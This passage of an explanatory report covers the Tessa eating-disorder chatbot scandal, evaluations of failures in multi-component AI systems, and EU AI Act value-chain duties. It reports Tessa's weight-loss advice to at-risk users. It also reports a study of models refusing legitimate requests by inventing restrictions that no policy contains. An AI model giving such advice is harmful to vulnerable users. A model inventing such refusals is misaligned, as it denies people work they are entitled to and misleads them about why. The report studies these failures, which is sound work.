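NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022, after a clinical trial with good results, and paid nothing for the chatbot. Later that year Cass added an "enhanced question and answer feature" that used generative AI, so Tessa could give replies that nobody had written or read in advance.

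### The advice and the explanations

On 24 May 2023 news broke that NEDA was closing its staffed helpline. A NEDA vice president had cited growing legal liability as one reason for the closure (Fortune, 2023). People went to try the chatbot, and within the week it had caused a scandal.

Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people like her. It recommended losing one to two pounds a week, eating no more than 2,000 calories a day and maintaining a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). It also suggested daily weigh-ins. Alexis Conason, a psychologist, tested Tessa and got the same weekly weight-loss target. Doctors consider such advice generally safe for people who need to lose weight for their health, but wrong for someone with anorexia.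 NEDA disabled Tessa on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent NEDA her screenshots.

NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said in The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023) that Cass had counted about 25 unhealthy messages among the 25,000 that people and Tessa exchanged over that holiday weekend. That is 0.1%, but the 25,000 include every greeting and every message from a user. Neither NEDA nor Cass gave the share of questions about food and weight that got a harmful answer, which would be the useful figure.

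NEDA's explanation changed over the following days. In a statement to Cheddar News, it described an arrangement with "zero opportunity for generative programming" and blamed a hack. Thompson wrote to VentureBeat that Tessa was a "closed product" and that bad actors had been trying to trick it. She later accused Cass of adding the AI without asking. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, did not answer WIRED's questions and at first would not tell The Wall Street Journal whether Tessa had generative features. He later confirmed the 2022 upgrade for the Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) and said that it complied with the contract. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who had helped lead the research team but took no part in the later development, said that the version she built couldn't go off script.

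Rauws and Thompson could both be telling the truth. Software contracts often let the supplier improve the service without asking each customer, and a charity that pays nothing has little reason to study release notes. If that is what happened, nobody with clinical training checked the new feature.

They also disagreed about the warnings. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating disorders charity, reported that Tessa had urged her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit. NEDA passed on her screenshots and the wording soon disappeared. Rauws says the line came from the script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft says her team didn't write it. A version history would have settled this quickly by showing whether the line was in the script and, if so, who added it and when.

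Rauws told Michigan Public about another episode in early 2023, when NEDA reported an answer from the generative feature that fell outside its guidelines. If he is right, NEDA had reason to suspect months before May that Tessa was no longer running on a script alone. Thompson said she didn't know which episode he meant, and he declined to give details, citing the user's privacy. She had said that 5,200 people used Tessa before that weekend without complaint, which is hard to reconcile with Ostroff's screenshots.

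Tessa looks most like a failure to apply. The researchers had designed the programme to keep diet talk out, but the new feature answered without that safeguard. It could also be a failure by interaction, since the scripts worked on their own and the generated advice would have been unremarkable on a general health site. An investigator would need to know what instructions Cass had given the feature to choose between the two. Rauws said that Cass had restricted the feature's data to authoritative sources, but that would not have helped, because the target of losing one to two pounds a week comes from mainstream weight-loss guidance.

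Both organisations apologised. Thompson said Tessa would stay offline until NEDA and the researchers had revalidated all its content. The people who published their exchanges were professionals testing the bot, so nobody had to prove that an answer had caused an injury. The user in the family-advice example would have to prove that and find out whose part of the system produced the answer.

### Parts that pass alone and fail together

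Testing each component separately can miss the cause of a failure, as Neumann and Singh (2026) explain in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*. They describe a workplace support chatbot whose user writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed". One component fetches the user's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another, from a different company, classifies the combination as a mental health crisis, and a third writes a reply suited to a crisis. Although each component does its job, the employer ends up with a formal report about a passing bad mood. Neumann and Singh call this a cascade. Their paper is conceptual, but others have run experiments on the same problem.

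The largest study, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), tested six models from February 2026 on four safety benchmarks. Each model answered directly and then inside three kinds of scaffold, which is software that breaks up, repeats or checks a model's work. This produced 60,112 scored answers. Two of the scaffolds lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 percentage points. The third, called map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits a question into sub-questions, then has the model answer each one separately and combine the results.

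The effect differed greatly between models, which the averages don't show. On questions that test whether a model merely agrees with the user's stated opinion, the map-reduce scaffold lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8. Someone who tested the scaffold only on Llama 4 would have recommended it as a safety improvement.

Part of this is probably a measurement effect. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and the map-reduce software usually dropped the answer options when it split up the questions. Gringras found that removing the options could shift a score by 5 to 20 points even without a scaffold. A scaffold is not a value layer, but a vendor could likewise introduce software that unintentionally changes the form of a question, and never notice.

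Instructions can also interfere with each other. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) tested two Google models on a security task, independently varying whether the system message and the user's message were neutral or security-minded. The table gives the percentage of real cases that each model caught.

| Where the security-minded wording stood | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
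| Nowhere | 45.1 | 52.8 |
| Only in the user's message | 71.1 | 67.4 |
| Only in the system message | 97.8 | 98.5 |
| In both messages | 93.1 | 85.7 |

A score of 98.5 leaves almost no room for improvement, so the second warning could not have helped much, and it lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score by nearly 13 points. If a vendor wrote the system message and a deployer added the second warning out of caution, each could show that its own text improved the model, yet the combination would be worse than the vendor's text alone.

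A system message can also trigger habits that a model acquired in training. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026), researchers gave four models access to records and tools and counted how often they refused a legitimate request on safety grounds that didn't exist. This happened once in 396 attempts with neutral instructions, and 15 times in 380 (3.95%) after the researchers added general wording about privacy and data security. The models had invented restrictions on particular records that were not in any policy. The counts are small, but they are a good reason not to treat a chatbot's explanation of its answer as evidence.

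Fine-tuning each part of a system for its own goal can make the whole system perform worse. The Beer Game is a management exercise in which players run separate stages of a supply chain and each decide how much stock to order. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), copies of a small model, Qwen-3 4B, played all the stages. When each copy was trained to reduce its own costs, the chain as a whole did worse than with the untrained model. Training on the whole chain's costs worked much better, and so did a simple limit on spending. A vendor that fine-tunes for its own measure of faithfulness and a provider that trains for its own measure of safety could similarly make their combined system worse.

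A firm's choices can affect later models even when no firm is tuning a model to counteract another's choices. In *AI Supply Chains* (2025), researchers built chains of models and found that imposing a fairness standard on the first model changed the trade-off between fairness and accuracy in later ones, even when the later firm used a different standard. Explanations of a decision also became less faithful as the chain grew. A deployer at the end of a long chain may therefore receive an explanation that is wrong even though it was given in good faith.

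The parts can also change between the test and the accident. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) collect examples of providers altering a hosted model without changing its address. Between March and June 2023, the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed routing errors that had affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers also ran a small test with 25 prompts, in which a database function that Sonnet 4 wrote passed every check one day and failed one the next. They suspect a silent change, though ordinary randomness could explain a single failure. Their larger complaint is that outsiders can't tell whether a change in output comes from new weights, a new safety policy, a server fault or chance, because providers rarely publish version identifiers.

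### Asking another model to find the culprit

Someone still has to read the logs, and the obvious choice is another AI model. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating AI agents. People had marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step where the error occurred. The best automatic method named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2%. Newer models do only modestly better when they judge a log step by step. In *ReCast* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.5-27B found the marked step in about 16% to 32% of cases, depending on the test set.

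Even those scores may mislead, because the marked step is one person's judgement and a different answer might be equally good. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, cite a finding that always blaming the last step would be right 67% to 96% of the time on existing test sets. Their own method uses no human labels. It restores a simulated retailer's back office to its exact state before a chosen step, replaces the agent's action with one the diagnosing model proposes, and lets the agent carry on. It does this five times, then does the same with the agent's original action as a placebo, in case the agent would have recovered anyway. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

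Across 62 failures and 13 current models, the best diagnoser raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. The differences between the models were too small to rank them, and there were five failures that no model could repair. These results are far better than the labelled tests suggest, but they measure repair, and Canale and Soulis caution that an effective repair need not address the original cause. In the family-advice example, a working filter would have repaired nearly any dangerous answer, including one that the filter's maker had done nothing to cause.

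They also had five models supervise runs live, with a chance to replace one action before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol was one of the better models at explaining failures afterwards but the worst at preventing them. Skill at explaining failures, which an expert witness needs, is therefore no evidence that a model would work well as a vendor's filter, which has to prevent them.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) deals with harms that occur only if two steps both go wrong. Correcting either step alone prevents the harm, so each looks fully responsible, and their shares of the blame add up to 200%. But if one step has already been corrected, correcting the other makes no difference, so by that test neither looks responsible. Shah instead uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. In an artificial case where two steps were known to share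 the blame equally, the method gave them 0.44 and 0.45. Shah tested it on invented systems with simulated tools, so its accuracy on a commercial product is unknown.

### A replay test for the charity's chat

The same idea works for the failure by interaction, in which the vendor's demand for short replies led the provider's model to leave out the helpline number. Experts for the two sides could proceed as follows:

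1. Recover the exact request that reached the model that night, including the vendor's principles, any attached passages and the settings.
2. Agree on a reference model, an ordinary model with normal safety training, to stand in for the provider's.
3. Run the user's conversation 100 times on each of the two models, with the vendor's layer and without it.
4. Have people who don't know which combination produced each answer mark the harmful ones. Gringras found that a cruder scoring rule would have altered four out of five findings, so the sides should agree on the rule in advance.

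Suppose the harmful answers per 100 replays come out like this:

| | Without the layer | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 2 |
| Provider's model | 1 | 12 |

Courts often ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's part. Removing the layer cuts the rate of harmful answers from 12 to 1, and replacing the provider's model with the reference model cuts it from 12 to 2. Either change would have prevented most of the harmful answers, so the provider and the vendor both probably caused this one. But the two reductions add up to 21, which is more than the original 12, so this is Shah's double counting again.

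The Shapley value avoids this by adding the parts one at a time, in both possible orders.

- *Model first.* The provider's model raises the count from 0 to 1, so it adds 1. The layer then raises it from 1 to 12 and adds 11.
- *Layer first.* The layer raises the count from 0 to 2, so it adds 2. The provider's model then raises it from 2 to 12 and adds 10.

The model's average is (1 + 10) / 2 = 5.5 and the layer's is (11 + 2) / 2 = 6.5, which add up to 12. Equivalently, the model causes 1 harmful answer by itself, the layer causes 2, and the formula divides equally the remaining 9, which occur only when the two are combined. Applied to the user's loss of 200,000, it would assign about 91,667 to the provider and 108,333 to the vendor.

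A judge should be slow to order those payments, because the formula measures how much each part contributed to the harmful answers, not how anyone behaved. If the provider had warned customers that demands for brevity can suppress helpline numbers, and the vendor had ignored the warning, most people would blame the vendor. If the vendor had instead tested its layer thoroughly on an older version of the model, which the provider then replaced without notice, most people would blame the provider. All four counts could be the same in both cases, and the split would still be 5.5 to 6.5.

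The result also depends on choices the sides will dispute. If the experts chose a reference model that gave 8 harmful answers under the layer instead of 2, the model's share would fall to 2.5 and the layer's would rise to 9.5. The calculation also leaves out the charity, which chose the product and left it running at night with nobody on duty. If the experts count the charity as a third contributor, because there would have been no chat without it, the formula gives it the largest share: 4.5, against 4 for the layer and 3.5 for the model. The charity was certainly necessary for the harm, but that doesn't make it the most to blame.

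A hundred replays are also too few to distinguish similar rates. A count of 12 is compatible with a true rate from about 7 to 20 per 100, and counts of 0, 1 and 2 don't reliably indicate different rates. Several thousand runs would cost little and narrow the range, but they would still establish only how often the system gives such answers, and the court has to decide about a single answer given on a particular night.

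The other two failures would look different. In the failure by design, the layer's instructions call for patience whatever the danger, so nearly any model would give the harmful advice. If the counts were 0 and 1 without the layer and 90 and 92 with it, the shares would be 1.5 for the model and 90.5 for the layer, though the counts alone would show that the problem lay in the layer. In the failure to apply, the test could mislead, because the filter is working again on the day of the replay and catches the dangerous answers, so the product looks safe. The timeout would show up only in a log entry from that night.

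Hosted models add a further difficulty because the same prompt can produce different answers. Shah notes that even with the randomness setting at zero, answers vary with rounding in the arithmetic and with how many other customers' requests the server is handling. This is why the test counts answers over many runs. Providers also retire old models, and a lawsuit can easily continue after the model involved is gone. A vendor that builds on a downloadable model can keep a copy and, with fixed settings on its own machine, reproduce an answer exactly. The vendors with the best evidence may therefore be those that, like Gloo with its fine-tuned models, have no company above them to claim against.

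### The records, and who has them

A replay needs an accurate copy of what ran, and most of the information is in the hands of companies that the injured user may be suing. The usual position is roughly this:

| Record | What it can establish | Who holds it now |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation as the user saw it | The harmful answer and its date | The deployer, and often the vendor; the user, if they took screenshots |
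| The full request sent to the model | What the layer added or removed | The vendor; the provider receives it but may soon delete it |
| Past versions of the vendor's principles and scripts | Who wrote a line, and when | The vendor |
| Exact model version, server faults and changes to safety settings | Whether the model had changed since the last test | The provider; the vendor usually sees only a model name |
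| Routing decisions, and whether each reply was scripted or generated | Which part produced the answer | The vendor |
| Filter decisions, including timeouts | Whether the layer took effect | The vendor |
| Passages retrieved for the answer | Whether a source supplied the bad advice | The vendor; the deployer, if the product shows citations |
| Test results before launch and after each update | What each firm could have known | Each firm, for its own part |
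| Complaints, fixes and notices of changes | Who knew, and when | The deployer and the vendor |

The vendor appears in nearly every row, and it alone holds several of the records. A deployer can easily keep its own records by saving each conversation with the time, the model name and whatever data the vendor sends back. Chishti and colleagues recommend that deployers also run a fixed set of test questions several times after every update and store the results with the prompt and the model version. For the charity, the set would include a dozen messages from users who describe being hurt. A list of the product's components, like the inventories that some software buyers require, would at least show the charity whose records to ask for.

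Outsiders rarely see the most important text, the system prompt, because companies seldom publish it. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) relied on leaked and reconstructed copies to study 407 system prompts from 62 vendors. Most of the text dealt with how the product should operate, and relatively little with values or refusals. An investigator who read only the vendor's moral principles could therefore miss the cause of a failure. In the failure by interaction, for example, the instruction that removed the helpline number was partly about reply length.

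An injured user may be able to obtain these records through a court, and some laws let judges presume a defect or a causal link when a company withholds them. Neither helps much if the records no longer exist, and privacy is one reason they might not. A person living with a violent partner has good reason to want the chat deleted, and a charity that keeps full transcripts of every conversation could put users at risk. It could encrypt the transcripts and store them for a fixed period away from the user's device, but it would have to decide to do this before anything went wrong.

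Evidence can also disappear when a company closes. In August 2026 a medical journal corrected a 2018 study of Tess, an earlier chatbot from the company that ran Tessa. The researchers had to delete an example of the bot's replies because they could no longer check it. Fulmer, Joerin and colleagues (2026), in *Correction*, explain that X2AI is no longer in business and that the original transcripts, which it was required to keep for seven years, no longer exist.

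## The EU AI Act's rules for the value chain

Much of the argument over Tessa was about who had known what, and when. For the riskiest uses of AI, Article 25 of the EU AI Act will soon require firms to exchange that kind of information before anything goes wrong. The Act is an EU regulation that entered into force in August 2024. Article 25 determines which firm in a value chain (the companies that each contribute to a product) has the main duties, and what the other firms must give it. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, amended the Act on 8 July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

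A firm that breaks the Act answers to a regulator, while an injured user's claim depends on other laws, such as the EU's revised product liability rules.

### Models, systems and roles

A firm's duties under the EU AI Act depend mostly on how people use the AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sets out four levels of risk. The EU bans nine practices and places strict duties on high-risk uses, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. Firms have lighter transparency duties for chatbots and almost no duties for most other uses.

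The Act also distinguishes a model from a system. A laboratory trains a model, and a system is the working product around it, with its instructions, filters and screen. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the law with the changes marked, contains the definitions of the firms' roles. Under the Act, a provider is a firm that develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name, free or for money. A deployer uses a system under its own authority.

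In the family-advice example, the laboratory is the AI Act provider of the model. The vendor is probably the AI Act provider of a system, because its layer and the model together form a product that customers can put to many uses. The charity is a deployer if it only switches that product on. If it had the chat service built and offers it under its own name, it may also be an AI Act provider. The same rules apply to an American vendor, since the Act covers foreign firms when people in the EU use their systems' output.

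### Three ways to take over the main duties

The AI Act provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, document it, keep logs and put it through a conformity assessment, which is a formal check against the Act's requirements. Under Article 25(1), another firm takes on these duties if it does any one of three things:

1. It puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. The firms may agree by contract to allocate the duties differently.
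2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system stays high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

This follows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, which matches the amendments in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Only the rule on names leaves room for a contract. A school that reconfigures a chatbot to rank applicants can pay someone else to do the compliance work, but it can't sign away its status. (A separate paragraph covers manufacturers of regulated products that contain AI safety components.)

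A modification is substantial if it was not planned for in the original conformity assessment and either affects compliance or changes the purpose the assessment covered. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool approved for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its personnel department then uses the tool to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Those changes would probably be substantial.

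Other changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the tool for all its vacancies, retrain it on the past year's applications or lower the cut-off score in the vendor's settings. The vendor might replace the underlying model with a newer one. Each change could affect who gets an interview, and whether it is substantial depends largely on what the vendor wrote into its first assessment. Schnurr points out that vendors can therefore choose strategically how broadly to draw that assessment. A vendor with a setting like Gloo's for religious traditions could assess all three traditions at the start and let customers switch freely. If it assessed only one, a customer that switched to another might become the provider under the AI Act.

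A company can change an AI system's purpose without making any technical change to it. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company licenses a general-purpose system, sends it CVs with a carefully written prompt and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. This makes the company the provider of a high-risk system under the AI Act. The simplest kind of value layer is also a prompt, so a page of instructions can bring a firm under the Act's strictest duties short of a ban.

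The rule is less clear when staff drift into such a use. Personnel officers might use a general assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates but still rank them by hand. University teachers might use one to draft exam questions and sample solutions. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into AI Act providers. The rule also fits AI agents poorly, because an agent with access to a company's files might begin sorting candidates even though nobody chose that purpose.

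Marketing matters more under the Act than under terms like Gloo's. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by the provider's instructions, technical documents, sales materials and statements. A vendor that advertises its layer for school admissions has therefore given it a high-risk purpose and has the main duties from the start.

### What suppliers must hand over

When another firm takes over, the original provider stops being the AI Act provider of that particular system. It must still cooperate closely and supply the information, technical access and other help that its successor needs in order to comply. The 2026 amendment lists what this includes where relevant:

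- technical documentation good enough to assess compliance
- known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

Gloo's ban on customers monitoring the performance of AI Studio would be hard to reconcile with the last of these.

A supplier can avoid the duty to help by clearly specifying that its system may not be changed into a high-risk one. A customer that ignores this restriction still becomes the provider under the AI Act and takes on all of a provider's duties, but it has no right to the supplier's documents. It would struggle to complete a conformity assessment for a product it can't inspect, so a school or employer that finds such a restriction should choose another supplier.

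The exemption sets aside all of paragraph 2, including the rule that the original provider loses its status. Read literally, this means a supplier that had forbidden high-risk use would remain the AI Act provider of a system that someone else made high-risk against its wishes. Lawmakers can hardly have intended that, since the exemption goes on to mention only the duty to cooperate and hand over documents.

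Paragraph 4 requires the AI Act provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies a system, model, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art, the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The amendment added models to the list by name, so laboratories that supply them are clearly covered. A value layer also fits the list, whether the vendor sells a filter, a collection of documents or a routing service. Paragraph 4 contains no opt-out like the one in paragraph 2.

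Under the Act, firms that publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence need no agreement, unless they publish a general-purpose model. The exception therefore covers a vendor that releases its filter's code but not a laboratory that releases a large language model. The European Commission's short summary of the article mentions the exception for "open-source tools" but omits this limit, which could mislead a firm that reads only the summary. It is also hard to see how a laboratory would sign an agreement with everyone who downloads its model.

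### Who can be fined

The amendment made breaches of paragraphs 2 and 4 punishable in their own right, under the part of Article 99 that allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The limit is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and mid-sized ones. A small vendor with a turnover of €2 million could pay at most €60,000 for refusing to share what it knows, while a laboratory with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million.

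The new wording applies to the obligations of "providers and operators". The Act defines an operator as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. A firm that supplies only written principles or a library of documents may be none of these. It would have to sign an agreement under paragraph 4, but a regulator might have no clear power to fine it for refusing.

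### The same layer in a charity and in a school

Advice about troubles at home is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If the charity's chat stays outside the list, Article 25 imposes no duties on any of the three firms, even though a wrong answer could put someone in hospital. The vendor would not have to disclose that its filter lets answers through when the server times out, and the laboratory would not have to explain how its model treats unclear reports of abuse.

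Small changes to the product could alter that. The list includes emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data (data about a person's body or behaviour). A service that detects fear in typed words doesn't qualify, but a telephone version that detected it in a caller's voice might. A product sold as treatment could also come under the Act through the rules on medical devices.

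Suppose a group of church schools uses the same layer to rank applicants from their essays and family statements. Because the layer gives great weight to keeping families together, the tool marks down children whose parents have separated. Admissions are on the list, so Article 25 applies, and the main duties fall on whoever gave the tool its purpose or name.

| How the tool came about | AI Act provider of the tool | What the other firms owe |
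|---|---|---|
| The schools write an admissions prompt for the vendor's general-purpose product | The schools | The vendor must cooperate, unless it ruled out high-risk use |
| The vendor builds and sells an admissions tool under its own name | The vendor | The laboratory must sign a written agreement with the vendor; the schools have a deployer's duties |
| The schools put their name on the vendor's admissions tool | The schools, unless a contract leaves the duties with the vendor | The vendor must cooperate |
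| The schools add the layer to another company's approved admissions tool | The schools, if the change is substantial | The tool's maker must cooperate; the vendor must sign a written agreement with the schools |

In the schools' version, the regulator would turn to the schools first no matter how the system failed, but the duty to share information helps more with some failures than with others. In a failure by design, the schools should learn of the family-first principle from the vendor's documents before they rank any children. In a failure to apply, a filter that fails under load is the kind of known failure mode that the vendor must disclose. In a failure by interaction, the vendor and the laboratory may both be unaware of the problem and so unable to disclose it. The schools would then have to find it by testing the finished tool.

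Schnurr describes a similar gap in a hospital that runs four approved AI systems from different companies. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another uses that estimate to guide the anaesthetic, and a third uses it to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. The company that makes the first system updates it to be more accurate for elderly patients, under a plan that its assessment already covered. The alarm system was tuned to the old scores and may now work worse, although nobody has changed it. No single system has undergone a substantial modification, which would normally trigger a new assessment.

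### What the charity's chat must still comply with

Three other sets of rules apply even when Article 25 does not.

Since 2 August 2026, people in the EU have had a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system, as the European Commission's *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* (2026) announced. The law firm Covington explains that, under the draft guidelines, a chatbot's provider, as defined in the AI Act, must design it to tell people this. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. Piñeiro (2026), in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*, reported the publication of the guidelines on 20 July, less than two weeks before the duties began. The charity's user would therefore learn that a machine was answering, but nobody would have to tell them that it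 had instructions to favour reconciliation, or who wrote those instructions.

The Act's ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025. It covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort a person's behaviour, impair their ability to make an informed decision, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Both bans apply to selling and using such systems, and violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover.

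Openly advising patience is probably not manipulation, however bad the advice is. A regulator would have a stronger case if the vendor had used its principles to instruct the model to hide the existence of shelters or play on the user's fear of losing their children. Someone who depends on a violent partner for a home might also count as vulnerable because of their social or economic situation, though the charity would dispute that it was exploiting that vulnerability.

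Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, notes that the EU's general rules on product surveillance cover AI systems at every level of risk. A provider under the AI Act must also inform the authorities if it has reason to believe that its system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The vendor could hardly deny having such a reason once it had heard about the user's injuries and seen the conversation.

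The Commission's AI Office has exclusive power over general-purpose models, and over most systems whose maker also made the model or belongs to the same corporate group. A national authority generally supervises systems built by a separate vendor. If the Saudi company HUMAIN offered its chat service in Europe, it would mostly deal with one regulator. For the charity's chat, the AI Office would supervise the laboratory's model and a national authority would supervise the vendor's system, so investigating a failure by interaction would require both.

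### When changing a model makes a firm its provider

A vendor that fine-tunes a general-purpose model changes the model itself and might become its provider under the AI Act. It would then owe technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The Act doesn't specify how large a change makes the vendor a provider, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) fill this gap.

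Under the guidelines, the firm becomes the AI Act provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. As an indication, the Commission compares computing work. The change counts as significant if it takes more than one third of the computation used for the original training. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single piece of arithmetic. A firm that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a substitute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The substitute is one third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ for others. (Some summaries, including artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, present these substitutes as if they always applied.)

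Suppose a vendor fine-tunes a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). The model's maker trained it on 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. The vendor trains it on 20,000 sample conversations of 1,000 tokens each, going through them three times, for a total of 60 million tokens. A common estimate of training computation is 6 × parameters × tokens.

| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
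|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 8 billion × 10 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Threshold | One third of that | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| Vendor's fine-tuning | 6 × 8 billion × 60 million | 2.9 × 10¹⁸ |

The vendor's training run is about 56,000 times too small to meet the threshold. It would still be more than 11,000 times too small if the vendor had to use the substitute threshold for ordinary models. The invented model isn't unusually large, since the sample models in the guidelines took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

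Fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters, so that number cancels out, and the vendor would cross the threshold only by training on more than 3.3 trillion tokens. If the 28,000 documents in Magisterium AI's library average 10,000 tokens each, a vendor would have to train on the whole library about 12,000 times to reach that total.

A layer made of instructions uses no training computation, but the model has to process the instructions with every request. At roughly 2 operations per parameter per token, 2,000 tokens of principles would take 3.2 × 10¹³ FLOP per request, and a million requests would take 11 times as much computation as the fine-tuning did. None of this counts toward the one-third threshold, because it is computation for running the model.

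The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the threshold as deliberately high, so that firms become providers by modifying a model only in exceptional circumstances, and their duties then cover only the modification. A high threshold makes sense if the aim is to catch new capabilities, which usually take a lot of computation to create. Changing a model's values takes much less. Twenty thousand conversations could be enough to teach a model to recommend reconciliation, yet the vendor would not have to document the altered model, and the laboratory's documentation would still describe the original.

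The two tests therefore give very different results for the same firm. A vendor can become the AI Act provider of a high-risk system by writing a one-page prompt that turns a chatbot into an admissions tool, but it will almost never become the AI Act provider of a model by writing religious training examples, even if it spends thousands of hours on them. A vendor that trains a language model from scratch, as Longbeard has with some of its models, is its AI Act provider outright if the training exceeds 10²³ FLOP, the threshold for general-purpose models in the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

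### Products in the middle of the chain

The closest official-sounding description of a value layer comes from a paper on information sharing by Daniel Schnurr, a professor at the University of Regensburg. He wrote both of the 2026 papers cited here for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank in Brussels. The paper discusses "intermediate" systems that sit between a model and a finished high-risk product and add guardrails, an interface or output tailored to a setting. Its example is Microsoft's Copilot, which runs on OpenAI's models. Microsoft, Apple and Booking.com are CERRE members that supported or commented on the series. CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for its contents, but Microsoft has an interest in how far a supplier's duties reach.

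Paragraph 4 refers only to agreements between the AI Act provider of the high-risk system and its suppliers. Taken literally, it would require the schools to have separate agreements with the vendor and the laboratory, even though the laboratory may not know of the schools. The laboratory would owe the vendor nothing under this paragraph. Schnurr prefers a chain, in which the schools ask the vendor and the vendor asks the laboratory. He finds some support for this in one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles. The recital refers to inputs that the provider itself has incorporated into the system.

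A chain is more practical, since nobody can sign an agreement with a company they can't identify. Its weakness, as Schnurr acknowledges, is that Article 25 specifies little about what the laboratory owes the vendor. That would depend on their contract, and laboratories promise very little in their standard terms. Separate rules require laboratories to document general-purpose models for the firms that build on them, and Schnurr considers the existing template for this a natural starting point. But the template was designed for all general-purpose models, and a high-risk system may need more documentation.

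He leaves several other problems for regulators to settle:

- An AI agent may call on an outside web service while it works. The service's owner won't know that it has become a supplier to a high-risk system, and a free service is not the same as an open-source one.
- AI Act providers of high-risk systems must keep logs that are under their control. When the model runs on someone else's servers, they often can't get at the logs that matter most.
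- After a serious incident, the high-risk provider must investigate and report, but its suppliers have no separate duty to help. Whatever they owe has to come from the paragraph 4 agreement.
- Suppliers could face a flood of vague requests. Schnurr would limit requests to what a specific legal duty requires, and allow broader ones where an input does more to shape the system's risks.

On that last measure, a value-layer vendor should expect many questions, because its principles can determine which children the tool ranks last, even though they may take up only one page of a large product.

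Schnurr makes five recommendations. First, only suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system should have duties under paragraph 4. They should be able to rule out high-risk use, unless their conduct shows that they knew of and accepted it. Second, information should pass along the chain, with criteria for which requests are legitimate. Third, contracts should divide the responsibilities and provide for failures, with regulators ready to step in if contracts break down. Fourth, firms should match the channel to the sensitivity of the information. They could publish general facts, exchange details privately and show the most sensitive material to a regulator or trusted third party, though disclosing to a regulator instead of the customer would need new guidance. Suppliers should tell customers about updates without being asked, as well as answer questions. Fifth, the AI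 Office should publish guidance that gives realistic examples and specifies the information each duty requires.

The limit to direct contracts would do the most to change who answers. A laboratory that had dealt only with the vendor would have no duty toward the schools. This would protect companies that don't know where their models end up, and keep the rules for high-risk systems from spreading to every software supplier. But if the vendor went bankrupt or failed to ask the laboratory the right questions, the schools would have nobody else to turn to and would still carry all the duties. The proposed exception for suppliers that knew and accepted the use wouldn't help, because it applies only to those with a direct contract.

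### Dates and missing guidance

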